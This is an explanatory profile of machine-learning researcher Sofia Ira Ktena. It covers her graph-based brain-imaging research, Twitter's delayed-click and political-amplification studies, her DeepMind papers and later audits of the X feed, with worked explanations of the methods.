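# Sofia Ira Ktena: a research career from brain networks to Twitter, Google DeepMind and the Ellison Institute

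## Career, collaborators and present post

Sofia Ira Ktena, who also publishes as Ira Ktena, is a machine-learning researcher at the Ellison Institute of Technology (EIT) in Oxford. She works there on foundation models for medical science. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. She came to EIT from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Twitter in London. Her doctorate from Imperial College London was on computer analysis of brain scans.

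Her subject and the kind of evidence she used have changed with each employer. At Imperial she fitted models to existing patient data, in part to compare brains by their networks of connections. At Twitter she could study a live platform, and she and her colleagues used a randomised experiment to measure how much the ranked feed amplified politicians' posts (Huszár, Ktena et al., 2021, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*). The Economist and the BBC covered the result. At DeepMind she tested the fairness of medical image models on images unlike those they were trained on, and she contributed to a long report on the ethics of AI assistants.

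### Athens, Imperial and Boston

Ktena received a diploma in electrical and computer engineering, equivalent to a master's degree, from the National Technical University of Athens in 2012, and an MSc in biomedical engineering from Imperial in 2013. Her MSc thesis was about a virtual-reality platform for steering a wheelchair with the eyes. In 2015 she published related work with W. Abbott and A. A. Faisal on using virtual reality to let people practise steering this way safely.

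According to BioMedIA, Imperial's biomedical image analysis group, she stayed on there as a scientific programmer and in 2014 joined HiPEDS, a doctoral training centre for high-performance embedded and distributed systems. Her research was on the connectome, the map of connections in the brain. She completed a master of research degree in September 2015 and wrote her PhD under Daniel Rueckert. She later joined the HiPEDS advisory board.

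Ktena's doctorate is sometimes dated 2018 and sometimes 2019. The difference arises because the thesis, *Computational analysis and modelling of graph-structured neuroimaging data* (2019), has an issue date of August 2018 in Imperial's library record, but the university awarded the degree in February 2019.

Her closest collaborators at Imperial, apart from Rueckert, were Sarah Parisot and Ben Glocker. All four, with others, wrote *Metric learning with spectral graph convolutions on brain connectivity networks* (2018), which describes how to train a model to measure how similar two brain networks are. Parisot and Ktena also shared first authorship of a 2018 paper on predicting autism and Alzheimer's disease.

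During her PhD she visited the stroke group at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston on a short-term fellowship from the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO). Natalia Rost and Markus Schirmer supervised her there, and in 2019 the three published two papers with others on whether the state of a patient's brain network helps to predict recovery after a stroke. After this visit she did a research internship at Spotify in London, where she worked on machine learning for generating and understanding audio. The exact dates of the visit and the internship are uncertain.

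### Twitter

Ktena's first job in industry was as a machine-learning researcher on Twitter's Cortex Applied Research team. She worked on real-time personalisation, which means choosing what each user sees based on what that user has just done. The month she started is unclear, but she was there by September 2019, when she and her Twitter colleagues had a paper at RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems. The paper was about clicks that arrive late.

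Ferenc Huszár co-wrote that paper and three more with her, including the amplification study. Huszár, now a professor of machine learning at the University of Cambridge, had joined Twitter in 2016, when it bought Magic Pony Technology, a start-up working on image and video compression. The second and third papers, both from September 2020, dealt with more ordinary engineering problems. One was about how a recommender should try out items whose appeal is still unknown, and the other was about making recommendation models smaller.

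Ktena was second author of a 2020 paper, led by Luca Belli, on a public competition that used data from Twitter's home timeline while protecting users' privacy. Belli also worked on the amplification study, with Conor O'Brien and Andrew Schlaikjer of Twitter. Moritz Hardt of the University of California, Berkeley, took part as a paid consultant to Twitter, which disclosed the arrangement when it announced the findings in October 2021.

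### Google DeepMind

In that same announcement Twitter described Ktena as "now at DeepMind Technologies", so she had left before the study came out. *Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks* (Nair, Bartunov and colleagues, 2020) also lists her affiliation as DeepMind. The paper first appeared in December 2020, but the affiliation comes from a July 2021 revision, and authors can update such details between versions. The paper therefore places her at DeepMind by July 2021, and a move in late 2020 is plausible but unconfirmed.

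The paper was about mixed integer programming, a subject far from brain scans. A mixed integer program is a problem of finding the best values for many variables at once, within fixed limits, where some of the values must be whole numbers. Electricity grid operators face one whenever they decide which power plants to run. Conventional solvers search through the possibilities using hand-made rules of thumb, and Nair and colleagues replaced two of these rules with neural networks. The first network proposes values for some of the whole-number variables, which leaves a smaller problem for the solver to finish. The second picks the variable on which the solver should next split its search.

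They judged the result by the gap between the best answer found and the best that could still be possible. On three of the five datasets with the largest problems, the combined system's final gap was 1.5, 2 and 10,000 times smaller than that of the open solver SCIP. On a fourth it reached a 10% gap five times faster, and on the fifth it matched SCIP. Ktena's contribution can't be separated from those of the other eighteen authors, though she knew the type of network they used from her thesis.

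Her most regular collaborator at DeepMind was Olivia Wiles. Wiles, Sven Gowal, Taylan Cemgil and Ktena worked together on a 2022 paper about how models perform on unfamiliar data and on the 2024 medical-image study, on which Ktena and Wiles were equal first authors.

They shared first authorship once more, this time with Pinelopi Papalampidi. Papalampidi, Wiles and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback*, worked on diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. At each step such a model can make two predictions of the noise, one that takes account of the user's written prompt and one that ignores it. The software then combines them:

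guided prediction = plain prediction + *s* × (prompted prediction − plain prediction)

A large *s* keeps the image close to the prompt but makes results less varied and sometimes less attractive. Developers usually fix *s* in advance or vary it on a set schedule. Papalampidi and colleagues instead tried several values at every step, scored each candidate with small models that estimate qualities such as fit to the prompt and realism, and kept the best. This added about 1% to the computation, because the method computes the two predictions only once per step and the scoring models work on the diffusion model's compressed version of the image. Scoring full images would have added about 400%.

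Human raters compared the results with the default output of Imagen 3, a Google image model. They preferred the new method in 53.6% and 53.8% of comparisons on two general sets of prompts, 54.1% on prompts that called for a specific number of objects, and 55.5% on prompts that called for legible text. This is a small improvement over the 50% that would mean no preference, but the method requires very little extra computation.

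### The Ellison Institute

The same paper, from September 2025, is the earliest dated evidence of Ktena's present job. It lists her affiliation as EIT and notes that she did the work while at Google DeepMind. HUN-REN (2025), the Hungarian research network, held an AI symposium in Budapest from 8 to 10 May that year. Its speaker profile, HUN-REN's *Ira Ktena*, listed her as a Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, a rank she had reached by mid-2024. Hasson, Luc and colleagues' *SciVid* (2025), a July paper, also lists her under Google DeepMind. Neither proves where she was working that month, because papers often keep the affiliation under which someone did the research, and speaker profiles can be out of date. All three sources are consistent with a move between May and September 2025.

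EIT is a young institute that aims to turn research into commercial products. Oxford Science Park's *Ellison Institute expands team of field-leading experts* lists health and medical science first among EIT's four areas of work, followed by food security. Ktena is a Research Scientist in the institute's AI research team, and her main field is health and medical science, according to EIT's *Dr Ira Ktena*. Before joining EIT, she worked at DeepMind on foundation models for healthcare and cell biology, according to the institute, and in 2024 she co-wrote a paper on the medical abilities of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model.

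EIT's *AI Research at the Ellison Institute of Technology* describes these health models as a family that combines biomolecular, clinical, imaging and text data. One branch, BioFM, covers the structure and movement of molecules, and another, PatientJourneyFM, covers patients' records over time. EIT's profile of Ktena does not connect her with either branch, though her background would suit both. The institute's other AI interests include cause and effect, on which she published with DeepMind colleagues in 2023.

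EIT lists her as a supervisor. She has long mentored people in science and engineering, and she built a six-week data science course for Code First Girls, which teaches women to code.

### Some machine-learning basics

Nearly all of this work uses neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers, often millions or more. Training means running the network on examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and adjusting the numbers to reduce the error. Nobody writes the rule that the network ends up following, which is why so much of the research consists of testing.

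A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a category, such as patient or healthy control. In an example from Hasson and colleagues, biologists filmed pairs of flies and labelled their behaviour from a list of seven, including lunging, circling and not interacting. The classifier gets a 16-frame clip and has to name the behaviour in the middle of it.

Researchers hold back some of the data to test whether a classifier has learned anything general, because a network could otherwise score well by memorising its examples. The fly collection has about a million clips for training, 162,000 for checking progress and choosing between versions, and 322,000 for the final test. For a weather-forecasting task in the same paper, Hasson and colleagues split the data by year, training on 1979 to 2017 and testing on 2020. If they had drawn test days at random from the whole period, many would have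 fallen next to a training day with almost the same weather, and the scores would have overstated how well the model forecasts.

Even a careful test of this sort is limited, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a hospital that buys a classifier may have a different make of scanner, or older patients, than the hospital that supplied the training images. Accuracy can then fall without warning, and fall further for some groups of patients than for others.

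Foundation models raise the same worry on a larger scale, because they are meant to be used in settings far from those they were trained in. *SciVid* tests this directly. Hasson and colleagues gave six leading video models five scientific tasks: two on animal behaviour, two on weather and one on surgery. In the basic version, they left each model unchanged and trained only a small network on top to turn the model's internal description of a video into the required answer. All five tasks together took less than a day on a single graphics processor.

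The best of these combinations matched or beat specialist systems designed for the purpose on three of the five tasks. They fell short on weather forecasting and on the only medical task, following points on moving tissue during an operation. This shows that broad training can carry over to quite unfamiliar material, but an unchanged general model did not reach the specialist standard on the task closest to Ktena's present field.

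Her doctoral work is based on the last idea, the graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. In a graph of the brain, each node is a region, and an edge represents either a physical connection between two regions or a tendency for their activity to rise and fall together. A computer can store the graph as a table with one row and one column per region, where the number in each cell is the strength of the link between two regions.

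Graphs can represent very different problems. Nair and colleagues represented each of their planning problems as a graph with one node for every variable, one for every constraint, and an edge wherever a variable appears in a constraint. In part of her thesis, Ktena used graphs in which each node was a person.

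## Imperial College: learning to compare brain networks

Much of Ktena's doctoral work was about how to measure the similarity between two people's brain networks. Simple classification methods often need only such a measure. To guess whether someone has autism, for example, a program can find the few people whose brain networks are most similar to that person's and choose the most common diagnosis among them, so its accuracy depends on how well similarity is measured.

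### From scans to graphs

Most of the scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity while the person lies still. Software divides the brain into regions using a standard atlas and averages the signal within each region. It then calculates the correlation between each pair of regions, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely their activity matches. With 110 regions, each person's correlations form a table with 110 rows and 110 columns. In her thesis, Ktena examined how the atlas's choice and number of regions change the standard measures of a brain network.

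The obvious way to compare two people is to calculate the Euclidean distance between their tables, by subtracting one table from the other cell by cell, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. This distance gives no special weight to the connections that matter for a diagnosis, and it counts differences caused by the scanners as much as those between the brains.

Ktena, Parisot and colleagues (2017), in *Distance Metric Learning using Graph Convolutional Networks*, found that by Euclidean distance, people with the same diagnosis were hardly any closer together than people with different diagnoses, even within one site. They used scans of 871 people, 403 with autism and 468 controls, from ABIDE, a shared collection of autism scans from 20 sites with different equipment and settings. The longer 2018 version, *Metric learning with spectral graph convolutions on brain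 connectivity networks*, reported that, given one pair of people with the same diagnosis and one pair with different diagnoses, Euclidean distance picked out the first pair as more alike 50% of the time, no better than chance.

### Learning the distance

Metric learning means training a model to judge how similar two items are for a given purpose. Ktena and her colleagues did this with a graph convolutional network, a neural network that computes features for each node in a graph from those of nearby nodes. They knew of no earlier use of such networks for metric learning.

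Convolution was already the standard technique for images. A network slides a small filter across the picture and combines each pixel with the pixels around it. Brain regions don't lie on a regular grid, so the method needs another way to define which regions are neighbours.

The team therefore built one graph from anatomy and used it for everybody. Each of the 110 regions is a node, and edges join it to the regions nearest to it in space. Only the signal on the graph differs between people. Each node carries its region's row of the person's table, which lists how that region's activity correlates with every other region's.

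The network then filters the signal. With the setting that Ktena and her colleagues used, a filter has the form

y = θ₀T₀(L̃)c + θ₁T₁(L̃)c + θ₂T₂(L̃)c + θ₃T₃(L̃)c

where c holds one number per region, y is the filtered result, and the four θs are numbers that the network learns. L̃ is a rescaled version of the graph Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2). In this formula A is the table of edges, D records the total strength of the edges at each node, and I is the table that leaves a signal unchanged. Multiplying a signal by L compares each region's value with those of its neighbours.

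The Ts are Chebyshev polynomials, a standard series of formulas that are quick to compute one after another: T₀(x) = 1, T₁(x) = x, T₂(x) = 2x² − 1 and T₃(x) = 4x³ − 3x. Each extra power of L̃ carries information one step further along the edges. The highest power is K = 3, so a filter combines information from each region with information from regions at most three steps away. The network had two layers of these filters, and each layer produced 64 features per region.

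To compare two people, the team used a siamese network, which has two branches with the same learned weights. Each branch processes one person's graph, so the network treats both people in the same way. The next layer multiplies the two sets of outputs together. A final layer combines the products with information on whether the two people were scanned at the same site, and produces one similarity score.

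Training used about 43,000 pairs. A matching pair was two people with autism or two controls, and a non-matching pair was one of each. The network adjusted its numbers to reduce this loss:

J = (var⁺ + var⁻) + λ × max(0, m − (μ⁺ − μ⁻))

Here μ⁺ is the average similarity score of the matching pairs and μ⁻ is the average for the non-matching pairs. The variances var⁺ and var⁻ measure how spread out the scores in each group are. The margin m is the desired gap between the two averages, and λ sets how much weight a shortfall in that gap gets relative to the variances. Ktena and her colleagues set m to 0.6 and λ to 0.35.

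Suppose matching pairs score 0.7 on average, non-matching pairs score 0.3, and both variances are 0.04. The gap is 0.4, which is 0.2 short of the 0.6 margin, so J = 0.08 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.15. If training widened the gap to 0.6 without changing the variances, the second term would be zero and J would fall to 0.08.

### How well it worked

The team trained the network on 720 people and tested it on the other 151. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gave each person the majority diagnosis of the three most similar people, was right for 77 of the 151 (51.0%) with the Euclidean distance and 95 (62.9%) with the learned one. Judging by the numbers of matching and non-matching test pairs, the test group split 78 to 73 between the two diagnoses, so always giving the more common one would have been right 51.7% of the time.

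Results varied widely between sites. At one site accuracy rose from 50% to 90%, but at another it fell from 64.3% to 50.0%. These groups were tiny, and the percentages at the first site fit a test group of ten people, so the whole rise may have come from four of them. All 20 sites contributed people to both training and testing, so the experiment didn't test how well the method would work at a new hospital.

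The 2018 paper tested the idea more thoroughly. It split the data into five parts and used each in turn as the test set, so the result depended less on any single split. It also changed the loss. The original formula always rewarded lower variance, which can squeeze all the training scores towards two values and make the network worse at handling varied new data. The new formula penalised variance only above a set threshold. On ABIDE, the nearest-neighbour classifier now did 12.9 points better with the learned distance than with the Euclidean one.

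The paper also added data from 2,500 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The task was to tell men from women, and the learned measure beat the Euclidean distance by 13.3 points. Scores for individual pairs improved much more here than on ABIDE. The learned measure ranked a matching pair above a non-matching one 73% of the time on UK Biobank, against 58% on ABIDE. Ktena and her co-authors attributed the difference to the size of UK Biobank and its use of a single type of scanner. That is plausible, but sex may also be easier than autism to detect in a brain scan, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

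### People as nodes

Parisot and Ktena worked on a second method at the same time. In metric learning, each person has a brain graph, and the network compares two of these graphs. *Spectral Graph Convolutions for Population-based Disease Prediction* (Parisot, Ktena and colleagues, 2017) instead put everyone into a single graph, with each person as one node. Each person's brain correlations became their node's features, and the network was trained to label each node as autism or control.

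The edges added information from outside the scans. For ABIDE, Parisot and her colleagues gave each pair of people one point if they were the same sex and one if they were scanned at the same site, then multiplied the total by a measure of how similar their brain correlations were. Two men from one site therefore had a strong link, two men from different sites had a weaker one, and a man and a woman from different sites had none. The filters worked as before, but combined each person's features with those of similar people. During training, the network received everyone's scans but only some people's diagnoses, and it had to predict the rest.

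This approach reached 69.5% accuracy on the same 871 people, compared with a previous best of 66.8%. When the team rewired the graph's edges at random, the network did no better than a simple linear classifier, so the gain depended on having a sensible graph.

Parisot, Ktena and colleagues (2018), in *Disease Prediction using Graph Convolutional Networks*, extended the tests and raised the figure to 70.4%, compared with 65.3% for the best linear classifier. A graph that linked every person equally to every other scored 67.3%, so only about three of the five points gained over the linear classifier came from information about who resembled whom. The linear classifier also scored slightly higher than the 62.9% from the first metric-learning study, although the two studies divided the data differently. Learning a distance had greatly improved a weak method without making it the best way to diagnose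 autism from these scans.

Even those gains may be slightly inflated by two practices that tend to raise scores. In 2017 the team chose the network's settings by searching over the full dataset, including people it later used for testing. The 70.4% was the best result from many versions compared on the same divisions of the data.

The method did better on a second problem, predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. This dataset had 1,675 scans of 540 people, because most came back for repeat visits. Each node was a scan, and the graph strongly linked scans of the same person. Accuracy reached 80.0%, compared with 67.2% for the linear classifier and 70.4% for an ordinary neural network. Much of the advantage came from pooling repeat scans, which a patient at a first appointment would not have. Parisot and colleagues warned that the design could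 favour people with more visits.

They also named a more basic obstacle to clinical use. The network learns filters for one particular graph, so it has to be retrained if the graph changes a lot, and adding new patients changes the graph. They expected accuracy to drop at sites outside the training data, and suspected that about 70% might be the highest accuracy anyone could get on the full ABIDE collection because the sites differed so much.

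Using sex to build the graph also raises a question of fairness. If edges mainly join people of the same sex, the network's prediction for a woman depends heavily on the other women in the data, and there may be few of them. Ktena returned to this question after moving to DeepMind, when she co-wrote *How fair is your graph?* (Ribeiro, Shumovskaia et al., 2022), which examined fairness in brain-imaging studies that use population graphs. The work probably grew out of a 2021 project at LOGML, a summer school on geometry and machine learning. The project set out to find whether classifiers that use these graphs work worse for some groups, and to test ways of making their predictions fairer. The concern was that datasets with too few people from some groups could do more harm when sex or race also determined which people were linked.

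### Recovery after stroke

Ktena's visit to Boston led to a study that used much simpler mathematics. In *Brain connectivity measures improve modeling of functional outcome after acute ischemic stroke*, Ktena, Schirmer and colleagues (2019) examined whether the state of the brain's network helps explain how well patients recover from a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The study included 41 patients, 33 of whom had usable fMRI.

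They used two network measures. One was the number of "rich club" regions that the stroke had damaged. These are six regions on each side of the brain, including the thalamus and hippocampus, that act as hubs for long-distance connections. A neurologist who didn't know how the patients had fared counted the damaged ones by hand. The other was the characteristic path length, the average number of steps between regions, adjusted for the strength of the links. It is shorter in more efficient networks.

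The team then fitted linear equations to each outcome, with and without these measures. They started with several candidate variables and dropped the weakest until only statistically significant ones remained. The table gives R², the share of the variation between patients that each equation accounts for.

| Outcome | What remained in the baseline | R², baseline | R², with network measures |
|---|---|---|---|
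| Severity after 2–5 days | Severity on admission | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Severity after 90 days | Volume of damaged tissue | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Disability after 90 days | Age | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The increases ranged from 1.3-fold to 2.6-fold, but the largest comes from only 21 patients, because the others lacked either fMRI or a 90-day severity score. The team also used the same patients to choose the variables, fit the equations and measure the fit, and held none back for a test. Few patients had a poor outcome, so the equations depend heavily on those who did. Ktena and colleagues called the study a proof of concept and asked for larger studies.

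The study can't establish cause and effect either. The fMRI scans were done two to five days after the stroke, so a long path length could mean that the patient's network was already inefficient before the stroke, or that the stroke had made it so. Either would produce the same correlation with a poor recovery.

A much larger study has since given reason for caution about graph measures, which predicted stroke severity and outcome no better than a plain map of where the damage was. Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues (2025), in *Connectomic stroke lesion measures provide no benefit over basic spatial lesion features*, compared 21 ways of describing the damage in 755 patients in Bern, and tested each model on patients left out of its training. The map explained 41% of the variation in severity after 24 hours, compared with 37% for the best graph measure and 23% for characteristic path length.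 Predictions of whether patients would do well or badly after three months were right 66.2% of the time using the map and 63.0% using the best graph measure. A model that used no brain images, and relied mainly on how severe the symptoms were after 24 hours, was right 70.0% of the time.

This weakens the case for network measures as general predictors of recovery, but the two studies used different methods. Sperber and colleagues estimated lost connections by laying each patient's damage over a map of healthy brains, while the Boston team measured path length from the patients' own brain activity. The number of damaged hubs also partly reflects location, so its success in Boston fits the Bern result quite well. In a separate group of 182 patients, connection measures predicted problems with word fluency better than location did. The Bern study didn't test graph convolutional networks, so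 it doesn't bear directly on Ktena's autism work.

All of these studies, including the one in Bern, fitted models to patients whose diagnosis or outcome was already known. A careful test on held-out patients can show roughly how much information a scan contains about a disease, but not whether a doctor who received the prediction would treat anyone better. Finding that out would require giving the predictions to some doctors but not others, at random, and comparing how their patients did.

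## Twitter: late clicks and a randomised test of the ranked feed

At Twitter, Ktena could run randomised comparisons, which her medical work had lacked. She ran the first on a problem in advertising.

### Clicks that arrive late

Many advertisers pay only when somebody clicks, so Twitter had to predict how likely each user was to click on each ad. Campaigns changed so fast that the company trained its model continuously, and even a five-minute delay in updating it could make the predictions much worse. But a click can come a minute, an hour or a day after the ad appears. Twitter therefore entered every ad in the training data as "not clicked" as soon as it was on screen, and entered it again as "clicked" if a click came later. The first entry stayed, so the model learned from a false negative for every ad that somebody eventually clicked.

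Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) compared ways of correcting this in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*. CTR, or click-through rate, is the share of displayed ads that people click. Suppose users click on 20 of every 100 ads. The data then contain 100 negatives and 20 positives, so clicks make up 20 of 120 entries, or 16.7%. In general, a true click rate p appears in the data as b = p/(1 + p), so p = b/(1 − b). In the example, 0.167/0.833 recovers the true rate of 0.2.

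The calibration method lets the model learn the distorted rate b and then converts its predictions with this formula. The weighting method instead changes each entry's weight during training. A positive counts 1 + p times and a negative (1 − p)(1 + p) times, so the 20 positives count as 24 and the 100 negatives as 96, which restores the 20% rate. Nobody knows p in advance, so the team used the model's current estimate and proved that training still moves that estimate towards the right value. A third method, positive-unlabelled learning, cancels the earlier negative update whenever a click arrives. An older approach models how long clicks take to arrive but requires storing repeated snapshots of the data.

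The team trained each version on 668 million examples from four days and tested it on 7 million from the next day. The scores below, all for a deep neural network, show the percentage by which the model's prediction error was lower than the error from always predicting the average click rate.

| Method | Offline score | Live score | Live ad revenue per request (uncorrected = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
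| Uncorrected | 7.81 | 7.68 | 100 |
| Modelling the delay | 12.11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Positive-unlabelled | 13.57 | 12.27 | 137 |
| Weighting | 13.54 | 13.39 | 155 |
| Calibration | 13.58 | 13.37 | 154 |

The three new methods were practically tied offline but differed in the live test. Positive-unlabelled learning became unstable after two days, and its live figures predate that. The other two ran for a week and also raised the rate of paid clicks by 23%. The revenue gain may be smaller in ordinary use, because ads in the test were chosen without regard to advertisers' budgets.

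The paper's abstract reports a gain of 3 points over the previous best method. That figure matches the gap between calibration on the deep network and delay modelling on a simple linear model, which scored 10.59. When both methods used the deep network, the gain was about 1.5 points. On a smaller public dataset, using the linear model, the new methods did no better than the uncorrected one.

### A group that never had the ranked feed

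The amplification study used a much longer experiment, which Twitter had set up for business reasons. Until 2016 the home feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Twitter then introduced a ranked feed, which orders posts partly by how likely the user is to like, repost or reply to them, and adds some posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Twitter kept a randomly chosen 1% of users on the time-ordered feed as a baseline for judging the ranking.

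Ktena shared first authorship of the study with Ferenc Huszár and Conor O'Brien. The team compared the 1% group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed. When they began planning in late 2019, they also meant to study abuse and misinformation. They put politics first in June 2020 because better outside data were available for it.

The researchers identified 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, and measured who saw the accounts' posts between 1 April and 15 August 2020. They left out plain reposts and counted only viewers in the legislator's own country. They counted a post as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

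Algorithmic amplification is the extra share of users who see a set of posts in the ranked feed, compared with the time-ordered feed:

amplification = (share of ranked group reached ÷ share of time-ordered group reached − 1) × 100%

If a party's posts reach 2% of the time-ordered group and 3% of the ranked group, their amplification is 3/2 − 1, or 50%. Amplification of 0% means equal reach, and 100% means ranking doubled the party's reach. The team calculated this for each day and averaged the results. The measure counts people rather than views, so someone who sees ten of a party's posts in a day counts once.

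### Parties and individual politicians

Ranking increased the reach of every party in the main comparison, and more than tripled it for some. The team then compared the largest mainstream left-wing party in each country with its right-wing counterpart. Ranking increased the right-wing party's reach more in six of the seven countries. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking increased the Liberals' reach by 43% and the Conservatives' by 167%, and in the United Kingdom, where it increased Labour's by 112% and the Conservatives' by 176%.

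Being in government doesn't explain this. The Conservatives governed in Britain but were in opposition in Canada, and removing leading ministers and opposition figures from both countries' data left the results much the same. Far-left and far-right parties, such as Die Linke and AfD in Germany or Vox in Spain, were generally amplified less than moderate parties in the same country.

The team found no statistically significant link between an individual politician's amplification and their party, which at first seems to contradict the results for parties. Within parties, amplification varied from below zero to about 400%.

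Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. In a simple example, two parties have two politicians each, and each type of feed has 100 users. Every politician reaches 10 users on the time-ordered feed and 20 on the ranked feed, so all four have an amplification of 100%. On the time-ordered feed, nobody sees both politicians from the same party, so each party reaches 20 users. On the ranked feed, Party A's politicians both reach the same 20 users, so the party still reaches 20, an amplification of 0%. Party B's politicians reach two separate groups of 20, so the party reaches 40, an amplification of 100%.

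Huszár and colleagues did not measure how much of the real gap came from overlap. A party's total also depends mostly on its widely seen members, whereas the individual test weights every member equally.

Twitter offered its own explanation in a list of findings, which Belshaw quoted in *Twitter acknowledges right-wing bias in its algorithmic feed*. The company said its systems don't consider party or ideology, so two members of one party won't necessarily get the same amplification. A party effect is still possible, because the ranking learns from what people like, repost and reply to, and if those reactions differ between parties, reach will differ too.

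### News outlets

The team also studied about 100 million posts, by any user, that linked to political or general news articles from outlets with a large American audience. The differences here were much smaller and depended on who had rated the outlets' politics.

Under ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies media bias, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and outlets on the right only marginally more than those on the left, which it amplified by 12%. Under ratings from a similar company, Ad Fontes Media, ranking amplified the most left-wing group noticeably less than the others, by 10.5%, and the other groups differed little. The two companies disagree most about the left. For example, AllSides rates the news pages of the *New York Times* as leaning left, while Ad Fontes rates them neutral. The researchers began with AllSides alone and added the second set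 of ratings after other teams at Twitter questioned AllSides' reliability, but they endorsed neither set.

### What the experiment left open

Random assignment normally lets researchers treat a difference between groups as the effect of whatever they changed. Huszár and colleagues made a weaker claim because Twitter users influence one another. Someone with a time-ordered feed may see a politician's post only because a friend found it in a ranked feed and reposted it. This makes the two groups more alike, so the study probably underestimates the overall effect of ranking on reach. Users' influence on one another could also have made the measured gap between parties too large or too small.

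The ranking also changed during the years of the experiment, partly because Twitter used the experiment's results to improve it. Some people in the ranked group had switched to time order, but the team still counted them in that group. Both groups received personalised search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow, so the study measures only the effect of ranking the home feed, not the effect of all Twitter's algorithms.

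Twitter's public policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams all had to approve the paper before publication, though the researchers reported that none of them asked for changes. Twitter offered outside researchers aggregate data that would let them reproduce the main results, but not the raw records of who saw what.

The researchers could not establish why the right gained more, but suggested that parties might use Twitter differently. In its October 2021 announcement, Twitter said that finding the cause was a much harder problem and that it needed more analysis before deciding what to change. It distinguished unequal reach caused by an algorithm's design from unequal reach caused by how people use it, and regarded only the first as a problem. That distinction is hard to apply to a system that learns from its users, because the company chooses which of their reactions it learns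 from.

### Later tests of the feed

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. Most later studies were done after the sale and so tested a different algorithm. Outside researchers also had no access to a group that had never used the ranked feed, so most compared the same user's two feeds instead.

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) reported an audit carried out during the 2022 US midterm elections, just before the platform's major changes. Ranking affected the partisan balance of feeds, the paper reported, but the effect was small compared with the differences between people who followed different accounts.

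To study which kinds of post ranking favours, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected the first ten posts from both the ranked and time-ordered feeds of 806 American users in February 2023 and asked the users to rate them. Political posts in the ranked feed expressed much more anger than those in the time-ordered feed, by 0.75 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). Ranked posts of all kinds were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side. Users said they were less keen to see the ranked feed's political posts than the time-ordered feed's, although Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

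This suggests that the right's advantage may simply have come from its accounts posting more of what the ranking rewarded. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on the same feeds in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, using equal numbers of left- and right-leaning users. Right-leaning accounts reached more people in the ranked feed, while news organisations such as the Associated Press lost reach. Musk's posts appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 of the 376 users and in the time-ordered feeds of 94.

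Efstratiou and colleagues then compared 2,667 accounts, adjusting for several differences, including how often the accounts stirred up conflict and whether Musk had replied to or reposted them. After this adjustment, leaning right no longer made a measurable difference to reach, but left-leaning accounts still lost reach compared with neutral ones. The analysis can't prove what caused the pattern, and Musk's ownership can't explain a gap that Twitter staff had measured in 2020. Government accounts also lost reach in the 2023 data, whereas legislators had generally gained it in the earlier study. This difference may come from the date, the definition of a government account or the later study's restriction to American users.

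A second possible cause is that people reply to posts they disagree with. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected feeds from 715 American users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition, security or caring for others. The ranking promoted values that matched Republicans' own values better than Democrats'. Democrats' replies also tended to go to posts whose values they did not share, and X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Arguing with a post could therefore bring a user more posts like it. The team has not tested this experimentally, and its data on individual reactions came from only 149 people.

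A single figure for each party also hides differences between users. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) adapted the amplification measure to compare the posts that French volunteers saw with all the posts by accounts they followed. For volunteers on the left and centre-left, ranking made like-minded accounts 21% more visible and right-leaning accounts 31% less visible. For those on the centre-right, it made like-minded accounts less visible and accounts further to the right more visible, but there were only 33 such volunteers. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used test accounts and a similar ratio to study the 2024 US election. Once a test account followed a few partisan accounts, its recommendations soon filled with posts from like-minded accounts.

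The overall lean to the right has nevertheless appeared again on X. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that the ranked feed contained relatively more political and right-leaning posts than the time-ordered feed, but not significantly more left-leaning ones. Political posts as a whole rose by 14% from a baseline of 38% of the feed.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the feed changes people's politics, which none of these audits did. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the ranked or the time-ordered feed, paid them to use it for about seven weeks, and then surveyed their opinions.

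Among the 1,206 people who had started on the time-ordered feed, those switched to the ranked one became somewhat more conservative on current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, for example, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties did not measurably change. Switching people from the ranked feed to the time-ordered one had no significant effect on their political opinions.

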